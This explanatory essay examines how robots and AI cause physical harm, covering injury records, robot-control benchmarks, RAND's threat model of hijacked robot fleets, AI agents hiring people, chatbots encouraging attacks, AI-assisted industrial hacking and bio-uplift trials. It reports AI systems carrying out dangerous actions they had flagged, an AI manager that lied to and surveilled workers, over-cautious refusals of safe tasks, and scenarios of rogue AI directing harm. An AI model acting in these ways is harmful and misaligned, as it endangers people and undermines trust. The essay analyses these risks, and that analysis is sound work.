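Deaths are a small part of the harm. US employers must tell the federal safety agency when a worker loses a body part or is hospitalized. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Robots fixed in place caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mostly severed fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents, and the injuries were mainly broken legs and feet.

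The injuries differ because the machines reach different parts of the body. A robot arm closes on the hand of the person loading it, while a cart runs into someone's shins. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system that detects only a whole person will miss fingers at the edge of the machine.

The largest set of records comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, had three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. In about 85% of these, the worker missed at most a week of work. Cuts and bruises were the most common injuries. Six people were permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

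In 202 of the claims, nearly a fifth, the robot was powered off. These workers were hurt in other ways, such as falling or straining their backs while handling equipment. Overexertion accounted for about 21% of all claims. Falls, slips and trips were 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost. On building sites, five falls accounted for 99% of the $1.29 million cost of robot-related claims. A robot's motors can't have caused injuries that happened while it was off, though its weight might have. Any count of "robot injuries" therefore includes many in which no machine overpowered a person.

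Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, meaning that a person and a robot shared the work. This category included ordinary welding, assembly and handling, and the claims go back to 2001, before the newer robots built for contact with people were common. The figure therefore doesn't show that those robots cause most injuries. Reviewers could confirm that the robot had no cage in only 31% of the claims, and for more than half they couldn't tell.

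The Ohio data include one death, whereas Layne found six in the state. The two sources cover different years, and the Ohio insurance system leaves out most of the very large employers, which insure themselves and are the most likely to own many robots.

### Why the counts do not give rates

The number of deaths Layne counted hardly changed over time. There were nine in 1998–2002, nine in 2003–2007, seven in 2008–2012 and nine in 2013–2017. Over roughly the same period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from 50,000 to 400,000. Each robot may well have become much safer, but these figures don't establish that, because the installations are worldwide and the deaths are American. More importantly, a robot behind a fence exposes nobody to danger most of the time, so the number of robots installed doesn't show how many people were at risk.

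A proper rate would divide injuries by the hours people spent within reach of a robot that had power, but hardly anybody records those hours. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate even a rate per worker, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some firms. They found that robot-related claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years, and suggest that better safety standards may be one reason. The decline could also reflect fewer people working near robots, and the final year was 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

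The lack of data on hours also makes the maintenance deaths hard to interpret. Maintenance could be unusually dangerous per hour. Or it could account for most of the deaths because it accounts for most of the hours people spend next to caged robots, even if it is no more dangerous per hour than other close work. The 24 deaths are compatible with either explanation. The remedy for a factory manager is the same in both cases, but predicting injuries from uncaged robots requires knowing which explanation is right, since people would be near those robots all day.

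The available accident rates per robot are crude. Sanderson and colleagues cite figures of about one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturing had 96% of those accidents and 89% of the robots, which is about three times as many accidents per robot as in services and construction. The figures don't show whether this is because factory robots are stronger, worse guarded or used more.

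### Waymo's cars and Amazon's warehouses

Cars are an exception, because their mileage is recorded. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. A two-tonne car at 30 miles an hour has about 180,000 J of kinetic energy, about 260 times what an 80 kg humanoid releases when it topples. Strength therefore does not by itself determine how dangerous a robot is.

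The comparison is useful because strength is nearly the same on both sides. A robotaxi and an ordinary car of the same weight can do the same damage at the same speed, so a difference in injuries must come from how and where each is driven. The analysis is Waymo's own, and its result depends heavily on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to the streets its cars use. It also covers too few miles for a firm comparison of deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 270 million. Control can also fail even when the average is good. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that same November after several of them drove into a construction closure.

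Robots in Amazon's warehouses added a hazard and also changed the work people do. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were less common in those with robots, but minor ones were more common. They suggest that the pace of work explains the minor injuries. Robots take over much of the walking and heavy handling, and workers then repeat the same movements faster to keep up.

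The pace of work is a plausible cause, but this is hard to prove because Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots. If pace is the cause, the robots contributed to sprains and strains without touching anyone. Weaker motors would not have helped, though slower work targets might. Counting only collisions would miss both the extra minor injuries and the severe ones that the robots may have prevented.

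### Humanoids in front of an audience

Humanoids have a much shorter record, and a good part of it is video. In February 2025, a humanoid at a festival in Tianjin, China, lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it away. More recently, according to Mint, a humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and one kicked a small child during a performance in China.

The clearest case of injury happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei, China. A humanoid robot made by Unitree Robotics kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*. The museum's operator reached a settlement with her family.

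A humanoid robot's leg can kick out for at least four reasons. The robot may be replaying a choreographed routine, in which case it will kick at the same moment whether or not a child is there. It may be losing its balance and stepping quickly to stay upright, which can look like a lunge at the crowd. Someone may be steering it by remote control and misjudge the distance. Or its own software may have selected the movement. Viewers can rarely tell from a video which of these happened, and they can't tell from the Tianjin footage.

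The OECD entry, which an AI wrote, attributes the Xiangyang injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior" but gives no basis for this. A choreographed kick seems more likely, since martial arts demonstrations consist of such moves. If so, the robot did what its operators had programmed it to do, and the failure was that a child could stand within its reach. A barrier set farther back would have protected her. It would probably also have helped if the robot had stumbled or a remote operator had been clumsy, although a robot that can walk can also cross the gap. Better AI would have mattered only if the robot could detect her and change its movement.

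Mint reports that makers of humanoid robots said in mid-2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. The child Mint mentions may be the girl in Xiangyang. If so, the makers' statement is true only if losing four teeth is not a serious injury, and according to the OECD entry, it is. If the museum case happened after the makers' statement, the statement is out of date.

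Even a true statement of this kind would be weak evidence without the number of hours it covers. If serious injuries happen at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which is below 5% when *rT* exceeds about 3. Seeing no serious injuries in *T* hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T*.

A fleet that had spent 100,000 hours among people without seriously hurting anyone could still have a true rate of 3 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. If each robot worked 2,000 hours a year, that rate would mean six serious injuries a year for every hundred robots. Time that a robot spends behind Agility's plexiglass does not count as time among people.

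## What changes when a general-purpose AI controls a robot

Most robots either follow a programmed routine or are steered by a person. An engineer can work out in advance everywhere a factory arm will go and put a fence around that space. A robot controlled by a general-purpose AI chooses its movements based on what somebody asks for and what its cameras show, so nobody can list everything it might do. It can injure people by doing the wrong thing, even if it moves gently and never hits or squeezes them.

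### How an instruction becomes a movement

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses two AI models. A reasoning model plans the job, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns pictures and words into movement. Suppose someone cooking asks a humanoid to move a knife because she needs the chopping board.

1. Cameras record the kitchen, and sensors report the positions of the robot's joints. An error can start here if the AI mistakes one object for another.
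2. The reasoning model splits the request into steps, such as picking up the knife and finding somewhere to put it. It might choose a child's toy box because that is the only free space.
3. The VLA turns each step into target positions for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts one of Google's models to a humanoid, the VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only when that time is up. A person walking at a normal pace covers about two metres in 1.6 seconds.
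4. A separate controller converts the targets into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. It follows a dangerous target as accurately as a safe one.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that an error in one layer passes to all the layers below it. The VLA may be unable to stop such an error. The VLAs in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) cannot refuse a request, because movement is their only output. Developers can add a separate program that screens instructions, but these guards mostly catch blunt requests and often miss requests for an ordinary act with a harmful purpose, such as turning on a stove to burn someone.

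Some developers don't use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm directly, by calling ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place" or by specifying where the gripper should go. This is still slow and expensive, according to *LEASH* (2026), but it gives control of the movements to a model that can refuse instructions.

A factory arm on a fixed path needs only a controller, so it can't misunderstand a request. But it can't detect a worker who has climbed over the fence unless someone installs a sensor. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear. A robot that did this reliably might have prevented some of the injuries to maintenance workers in the records. General-purpose AI can therefore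 make a strong machine safer around people, but it can also introduce errors of judgment that a factory arm never makes.

### Why contact limits miss a knife handed to a toddler

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Holding up a 200-gram knife takes about 2 N, while ISO's clamping limit for a hand is 140 N. The robot would stay far below every limit because the limits apply to its contact with a person, and the knife would cut the child later. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives a similar example: pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The robot's movement could be almost identical in both cases.

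Alt and colleagues write that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. This is true of the contact limits, but ISO's general machinery standard treats any potential source of injury as a hazard. In practice, designers can assess only the tasks they foresee. They can foresee the tasks of a robot that loads a press, but hardly those of one that takes any spoken request in a kitchen with a child in it. Such a robot needs some ability to recognise danger for itself, and researchers have begun to test for this ability.

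### Google's ASIMOV tests and Hundt's mobility aids

Google DeepMind's main test of this ability is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the first version. Two leading models scored about 90% on its questions based on hospital injury reports, while random answers scored about 49%.

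Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues made the second version harder in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They used 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments, 287 short AI-generated videos, and 164 pictures that each came with a rule about the robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse at judging whether a proposed action would help, with a top score of 74%. On video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5. When the models had to point to objects the robot could safely handle, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

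These models were much better at describing a danger than at spotting one or applying a limit to a particular machine. They are now more than a year old, though, and some of the weakness was easy to reduce. After training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robot models broke the rules less often than any of the others.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and tests a model as it directs a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withholding tasks that the VLA probably can't do, and asking a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Hansen and Xu report that Google's newest reasoning model beats other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. But its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini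 Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

The independent study *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several language models would approve harmful requests in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. The study based the harmful tasks on earlier research and FBI reports on technology-based abuse, according to The Robot Report. The models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions. IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots* quotes Hundt as saying that "every model failed our tests" and reports that the models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's mobility aid.

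A robot needs very little force to take away a person's walking stick, and doing so can leave that person stranded or likely to fall. The study shows that models from 2024 judged such requests poorly, but much more capable models have since replaced them.

### Refusing in chat and complying with an arm

Newer tests compare what a model does in conversation with what it does when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks. These included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring containers labelled ammonia and bleach into one cup, and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll.

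The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the type of control. On the real robot, six of the models directed the grippers in 612 trials and refused in 18% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

Poor object recognition was part of the problem, and two models described the doll as a bag. But telling the simulated robot's model what the objects were hardly changed the refusal rate. In the real trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 attempts and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. Models complied with the burner request in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion in any of them, although the same models bring up these dangers when someone asks in text.

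*Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that the models refused to stab a doll more often than they refused any other task, and four of the six refused in most trials. They almost never refused to heat a can of compressed air, even though the can could explode and stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, so the exact refusal rates might change with other wordings.

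In many dangerous situations the request itself is innocent. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) built eleven tasks of this kind, including the knife and the toy box, and tested six models on them over 11,480 trials. In some trials the model answered chat questions about an imaginary robot, and in others it controlled a simulated arm. The model always received the information that revealed the hazard. If it refused, a simulated operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

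| Model | Unsafe actions in chat | Unsafe actions when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The three models listed by name are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The other three, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not become measurably less safe. Across all six, the models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 trials when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step and saw the results. In 73% of all unsafe trials, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

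GPT-6 Astra was one of the safe models in this test, with unsafe actions in at most 10% of trials. But in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found it unsafe in 71% of their tasks that paired an innocent request with a dangerous scene. Both studies ran the model at low reasoning effort, but they used different tasks and different software around it. Alt gave it a simple set of robot skills, including one for speaking to the operator, while Sun and Zhang ran it inside a coding tool that wrote programs for the robot. Neither study shows which difference mattered. Someone choosing a robot should therefore give little weight to its model's safety score unless the test used the same software and controls as that robot.

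A model can also be too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 situations, checking whether they chose the right response, gave the right reason and proposed a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met all three criteria in 56.1% of single pictures and 61.5% of picture sequences. It let the robot proceed in under 5% of the cases that required intervention, but held back in 42–49% of the cases where proceeding was safe. People sometimes bypass guards on factory machines, and they would probably bypass the safeguards on a household robot that held back from nearly half of its safe tasks.

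### RAND's argument about shared software

All these tests examine one robot at a time. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, is about what would happen if many robots attacked people at once. Tests have already shown that outsiders can hijack robots controlled by AI. If millions of robots ran the same software, an attacker who found one weakness might gain control of all of them. According to RAND, such robots may be "one software update or hack away" from an attack. The attacker could be a hostile state, a criminal or a rogue AI.

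Shared software can change the pattern of harm even when the average stays the same. Suppose a million robots each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of injuring someone. If their faults are independent, they will injure about one person a day, and engineers can learn from each accident. If they instead share a single flaw with a one-in-a-million chance per day of triggering them all, no one will be injured for about 2,700 years on average, and then all million robots will injure someone on the same day. Both cases average one injury a day, which shows why Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to probability times consequence.

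The combination that worries Vermeer and colleagues most is mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Unusual strength is not on the list. They set out what different attackers might do with such robots:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
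|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A sustained campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare using people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

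The table gives no probabilities, so it describes hazards rather than risks. Many of these hazards depend little on the strength of a robot's motors. A drone can stalk someone without touching them. In RAND's most detailed scenario, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, most of the destructive energy comes from explosives and stored fuel.

### Limits on what robots can do

RAND proposes three layers of remedies: safe design, security against tampering and hacking, and laws that include liability and bans. The guiding principle is that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues list nine possible rules, only one of which limits speed, range of motion and torque. The others mostly concern control, such as keeping AGI out of the software that moves the robot, blocking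 unauthorised wireless signals, and requiring a way to shut robots down safely from a distance. The rules would also ban weapons on civilian robots.

One proposed rule would let robots receive updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a moving robot, but it would not protect against an official update that an attacker had corrupted, which every robot would install while charging. That matters for RAND's concern about China, where many of the leading humanoid makers are based. A remote shutdown channel has a similar weakness, because it gives attackers another system to break into.

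Despite the paper's title, Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly, and that broad bans would rarely be desirable or practical. They concede that almost every restriction has an economic cost, because the same abilities make a robot useful to both its owner and an attacker.

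### Which of RAND's premises already hold

Millions of robots are already in use, if one counts driverless cars, drones and household machines as RAND does. Many share software with others of their kind, so a single error can affect a whole fleet, as the accidental fault behind Waymo's robotaxi recall did. Different kinds of robot are also starting to share software. Parada reports that Google's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data.

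General-purpose AI can control robots, but not yet as well as RAND's worst case requires. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls the model a clear leap and finds that it can come close to the top score on many separate tests, but still has trouble applying skills to new tasks and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic found that leading chat models could not control a humanoid without a separate model already trained to move it. On a good run, one of these chat models could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

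Onboard computing is also only partly in place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on the robot, but a VLA is far from the AGI that RAND has in mind. An attacker could instead run a larger model in a data centre and send the robots instructions. Onboard computing would then matter mainly for letting the robots carry on after the authorities cut the connection.

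The other premises are forecasts. RAND cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI could arrive before 2030, and surveys of researchers that suggest a later date. It also relies on a forecast that widespread use of humanoids within ten years looks increasingly feasible. A single attack could take over most robots only if they shared the same weakness. A city would be harder to turn against its residents if its cars, drones and humanoids came from many companies with separate software than if they all ran the same model.

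## How a machine with little or no strength can cause physical harm

Many people who doubt that AI is dangerous are thinking of a program on a server, with no motors at all. Munkittrick's argument in Discover, that such an AI cannot hurt anyone, can be written out in steps:

1. Physical harm needs a physical cause, such as a blow, a poison or a fire.
2. An AI can bring about such a cause only with a body of its own.
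3. A purely digital AI has no body.
4. Therefore a purely digital AI cannot cause physical harm.

Physical harm needs a physical cause, and a digital AI has no body by definition. The argument that such an AI cannot cause physical harm therefore depends on the claim that the cause must be the AI's own body.

The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* relays a reply to the claim that an AI could not change the world much without a body. By that reasoning, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country alone. The reply shows that great harm doesn't require personal strength, since a dictator's own strength contributes almost nothing to a war. But a dictator has soldiers who already obey out of fear, loyalty or the need for a wage, and an AI would have to obtain that obedience. The evidence on whether software can find a substitute for strength differs a good deal between people, machinery,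 knowledge and weapons.

### People who do the physical part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, they say that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. They point out that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back. Language models have also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

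These real examples show that people will gather and campaign because of something software wrote. But the people involved did nothing dangerous and had little reason to refuse. A crime boss, by contrast, asks his subordinates to risk prison, and he can usually have them punished if they disobey.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also hired people. The San Francisco company Andon Labs lets such agents run small businesses. The agent in charge of its café advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of an error. Luna later dismissed an employee for repeated lateness,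 which OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) calls the first known case of an AI manager doing so. Andon Labs remains the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, so they can turn to people at the company if an instruction seems wrong.

Strangers hired online have less protection. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly listed one day in February 2026 on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. Of these, 99 had been posted through software connections rather than the website. About one listing in six looked abusive. The tasks in those listings included supplying fake accounts, posing as another person, scouting out places and getting around login checks. The median price across all the jobs was $25 per worker.

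Posters in this market had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places their listings offered. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, sent in proof and never got paid. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't establish how many posters were AI agents acting on their own, because a person can use the same software connections. Workers can't tell whether a poster is an AI agent either, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a software connection.

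A worker who sees only one task may not know what it is for. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent could divide a crime into errands that each look innocent, so that the people running them have no criminal intent. Platforms for hiring people to run such errands exist, but Krook's example of an AI organising a violent crime this way is still hypothetical.

A machine can contribute to physical harm by encouraging a person to commit it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason Chail acted. Chail was mentally ill and intent on the attack, so the chatbot did not give him the goal.

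A lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, led a man to prepare for an attack. According to WTOP's *Lawsuit alleges Google’s Gemini guided man to consider ‘mass casualty’ event* (2026), Jonathan Gavalas came to believe that Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", held captive near Miami's airport. The suit says he went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck and look for a humanoid robot. He killed himself days later. Google replies that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The family's complaint, as Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit* describes it, claims that only the truck's failure to appear prevented an attack. If so, a chatbot with a better grasp of the facts could have been more dangerous, because it could have sent him to a real target.

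In such cases, software can contribute to the harm even though a person carries it out. English law does not excuse human helpers just because someone else committed the act. Krook notes that someone who encourages a crime can be guilty of it, and that a few approving words may be enough. A chatbot cannot be legally guilty, but a risk analyst asks only whether the harm would have been less likely without it.

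### Machinery that obeys commands

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security and the Idaho National Laboratory ran a test, called Aurora, to learn whether a cyberattack could destroy heavy equipment. According to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*, the target was a 27-ton diesel generator, about ten times as heavy as the largest robot in the German crash tests.

A generator that feeds a power grid has to turn in step with it. Several times, the testers opened the circuit breaker between the two and closed it again when they were out of step. Each time, the grid wrenched the generator back into step. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* reports that the coupling between engine and generator broke, the engine seized, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, attributes the damage to the mechanical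 stress of reconnecting out of step. All the energy came from the grid and the diesel engine, and the testers only operated a switch at the wrong moments.

Accounts of Aurora often make it sound more exotic than it was. Schneier's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* quotes an Associated Press report that described a turbine "spinning wildly out of control", and a later Wired headline attributed the damage to 30 lines of code. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) objects that Aurora did not demonstrate malware and needed no code to do the damage, and it wasn't an attack over the internet either. The test still counts against the claim that a digital AI needs its own body to cause physical harm, because software can send a command to a circuit breaker as well as a person can. The test injured nobody, so it counts as harm only under definitions that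 include damage to property.

Human attackers have since wrecked equipment outside a laboratory. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Such attacks rarely succeed. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error before it could affect them. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, and that attackers mostly fail because they don't understand the machinery well enough to know which command would break it.

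AI may supply some of that understanding. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial controls. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as a valuable target. The attempt to log in failed, and the security company Dragos found no sign that the attacker got through. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos also found the models sped up known methods but invented no new ones.

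By August 2026, American agencies, including the FBI, were warning that attackers were using AI-written code against controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, the agencies called this an active threat but listed safety incidents and equipment damage only as possible consequences.

Laboratory tests go further than the known attacks. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested two leading AI models on an isolated mock factory with real industrial equipment. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models reached their goal in all eight scenarios. In one, they found a robot arm and moved it within minutes. The models needed a person's approval before each exploit or physical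 action, so the tests measured their skill and speed more than their independence.

Keeping an industrial process in a dangerous state is harder than moving a machine once, because the controller keeps correcting the process. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task by connecting real commercial controllers to simulated industrial processes. They gave AI agents network access to a controller and a harmful objective, without explaining how the controller worked. The agents sustained the harmful state in 75 of 240 runs. In 98 runs they never read valid data from the controller, and in another 62 they changed something relevant but couldn't make the effect last.

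The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can get through a whole network to the industrial controls. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower exercise after getting stuck in the office part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started inside them.

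Given these results, current AI can probably help a hostile person damage poorly protected equipment. An AI injuring people through a power station or water plant on its own initiative is still hypothetical. A hijacked robot would be another piece of connected equipment, but one that can move towards people.

### Knowledge, and the hands to use it

An AI can also tell someone how to do a dangerous thing and leave all the physical work to them. People worry about this most in biology, because a contagious disease can keep spreading without further help from whoever released it. Doubters reply that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

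Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

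Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

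So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one.

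Two months before the trial's results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that words can convey more of what a motivated person needs than the assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

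Brent and McKelvey looked at what models can explain, while the trial by Hong and colleagues looked at what novices managed to do with the explanation. The case of one determined bomber shows that an amateur can succeed, but not how often amateurs do. The trial's paid volunteers, who stopped after four hours a day, may also be a poor guide to what a fanatic could do with years to spare.

The trial even supports Brent and McKelvey on one point. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a skill that was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. In the DNA task, part of the trouble was that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models can correct such factual errors, and much stronger models have replaced the ones in the trial, so a similar trial with current models could come out differently. It would still leave out some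 of the real obstacles, since Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials.

### Small drones and "Slaughterbots"

A drone carrying an explosive shows that a dangerous machine need not be strong, though it doesn't show that a machine can cause harm without a body. A 250-gram drone flying at 15 metres per second has about 28 J of kinetic energy, too little to fracture most skulls in the cadaver tests. But its motors only need to be strong enough to carry the explosive to the target. One gram of TNT releases about 4,200 J, six times as much as a full-size humanoid toppling over.

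A small explosive charge harms only what is close to it, so a drone carrying one must be aimed accurately. Because defences are imperfect, sending more drones raises the chance that at least one gets through. If a defence stops each drone 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In November 2017, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In the film, armies develop tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive. Terrorists obtain the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. The release coincided with United Nations meetings on such weapons, and the film had more than two million views within weeks.

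Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film *Slaughterbots* in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought it was very effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban, because its polished production hid leaps of logic. The film's supporters answered him point by point. In his rejoinder, published by CNAS (2018), he observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because their disagreement is as much about politics and how institutions react as about engineering.

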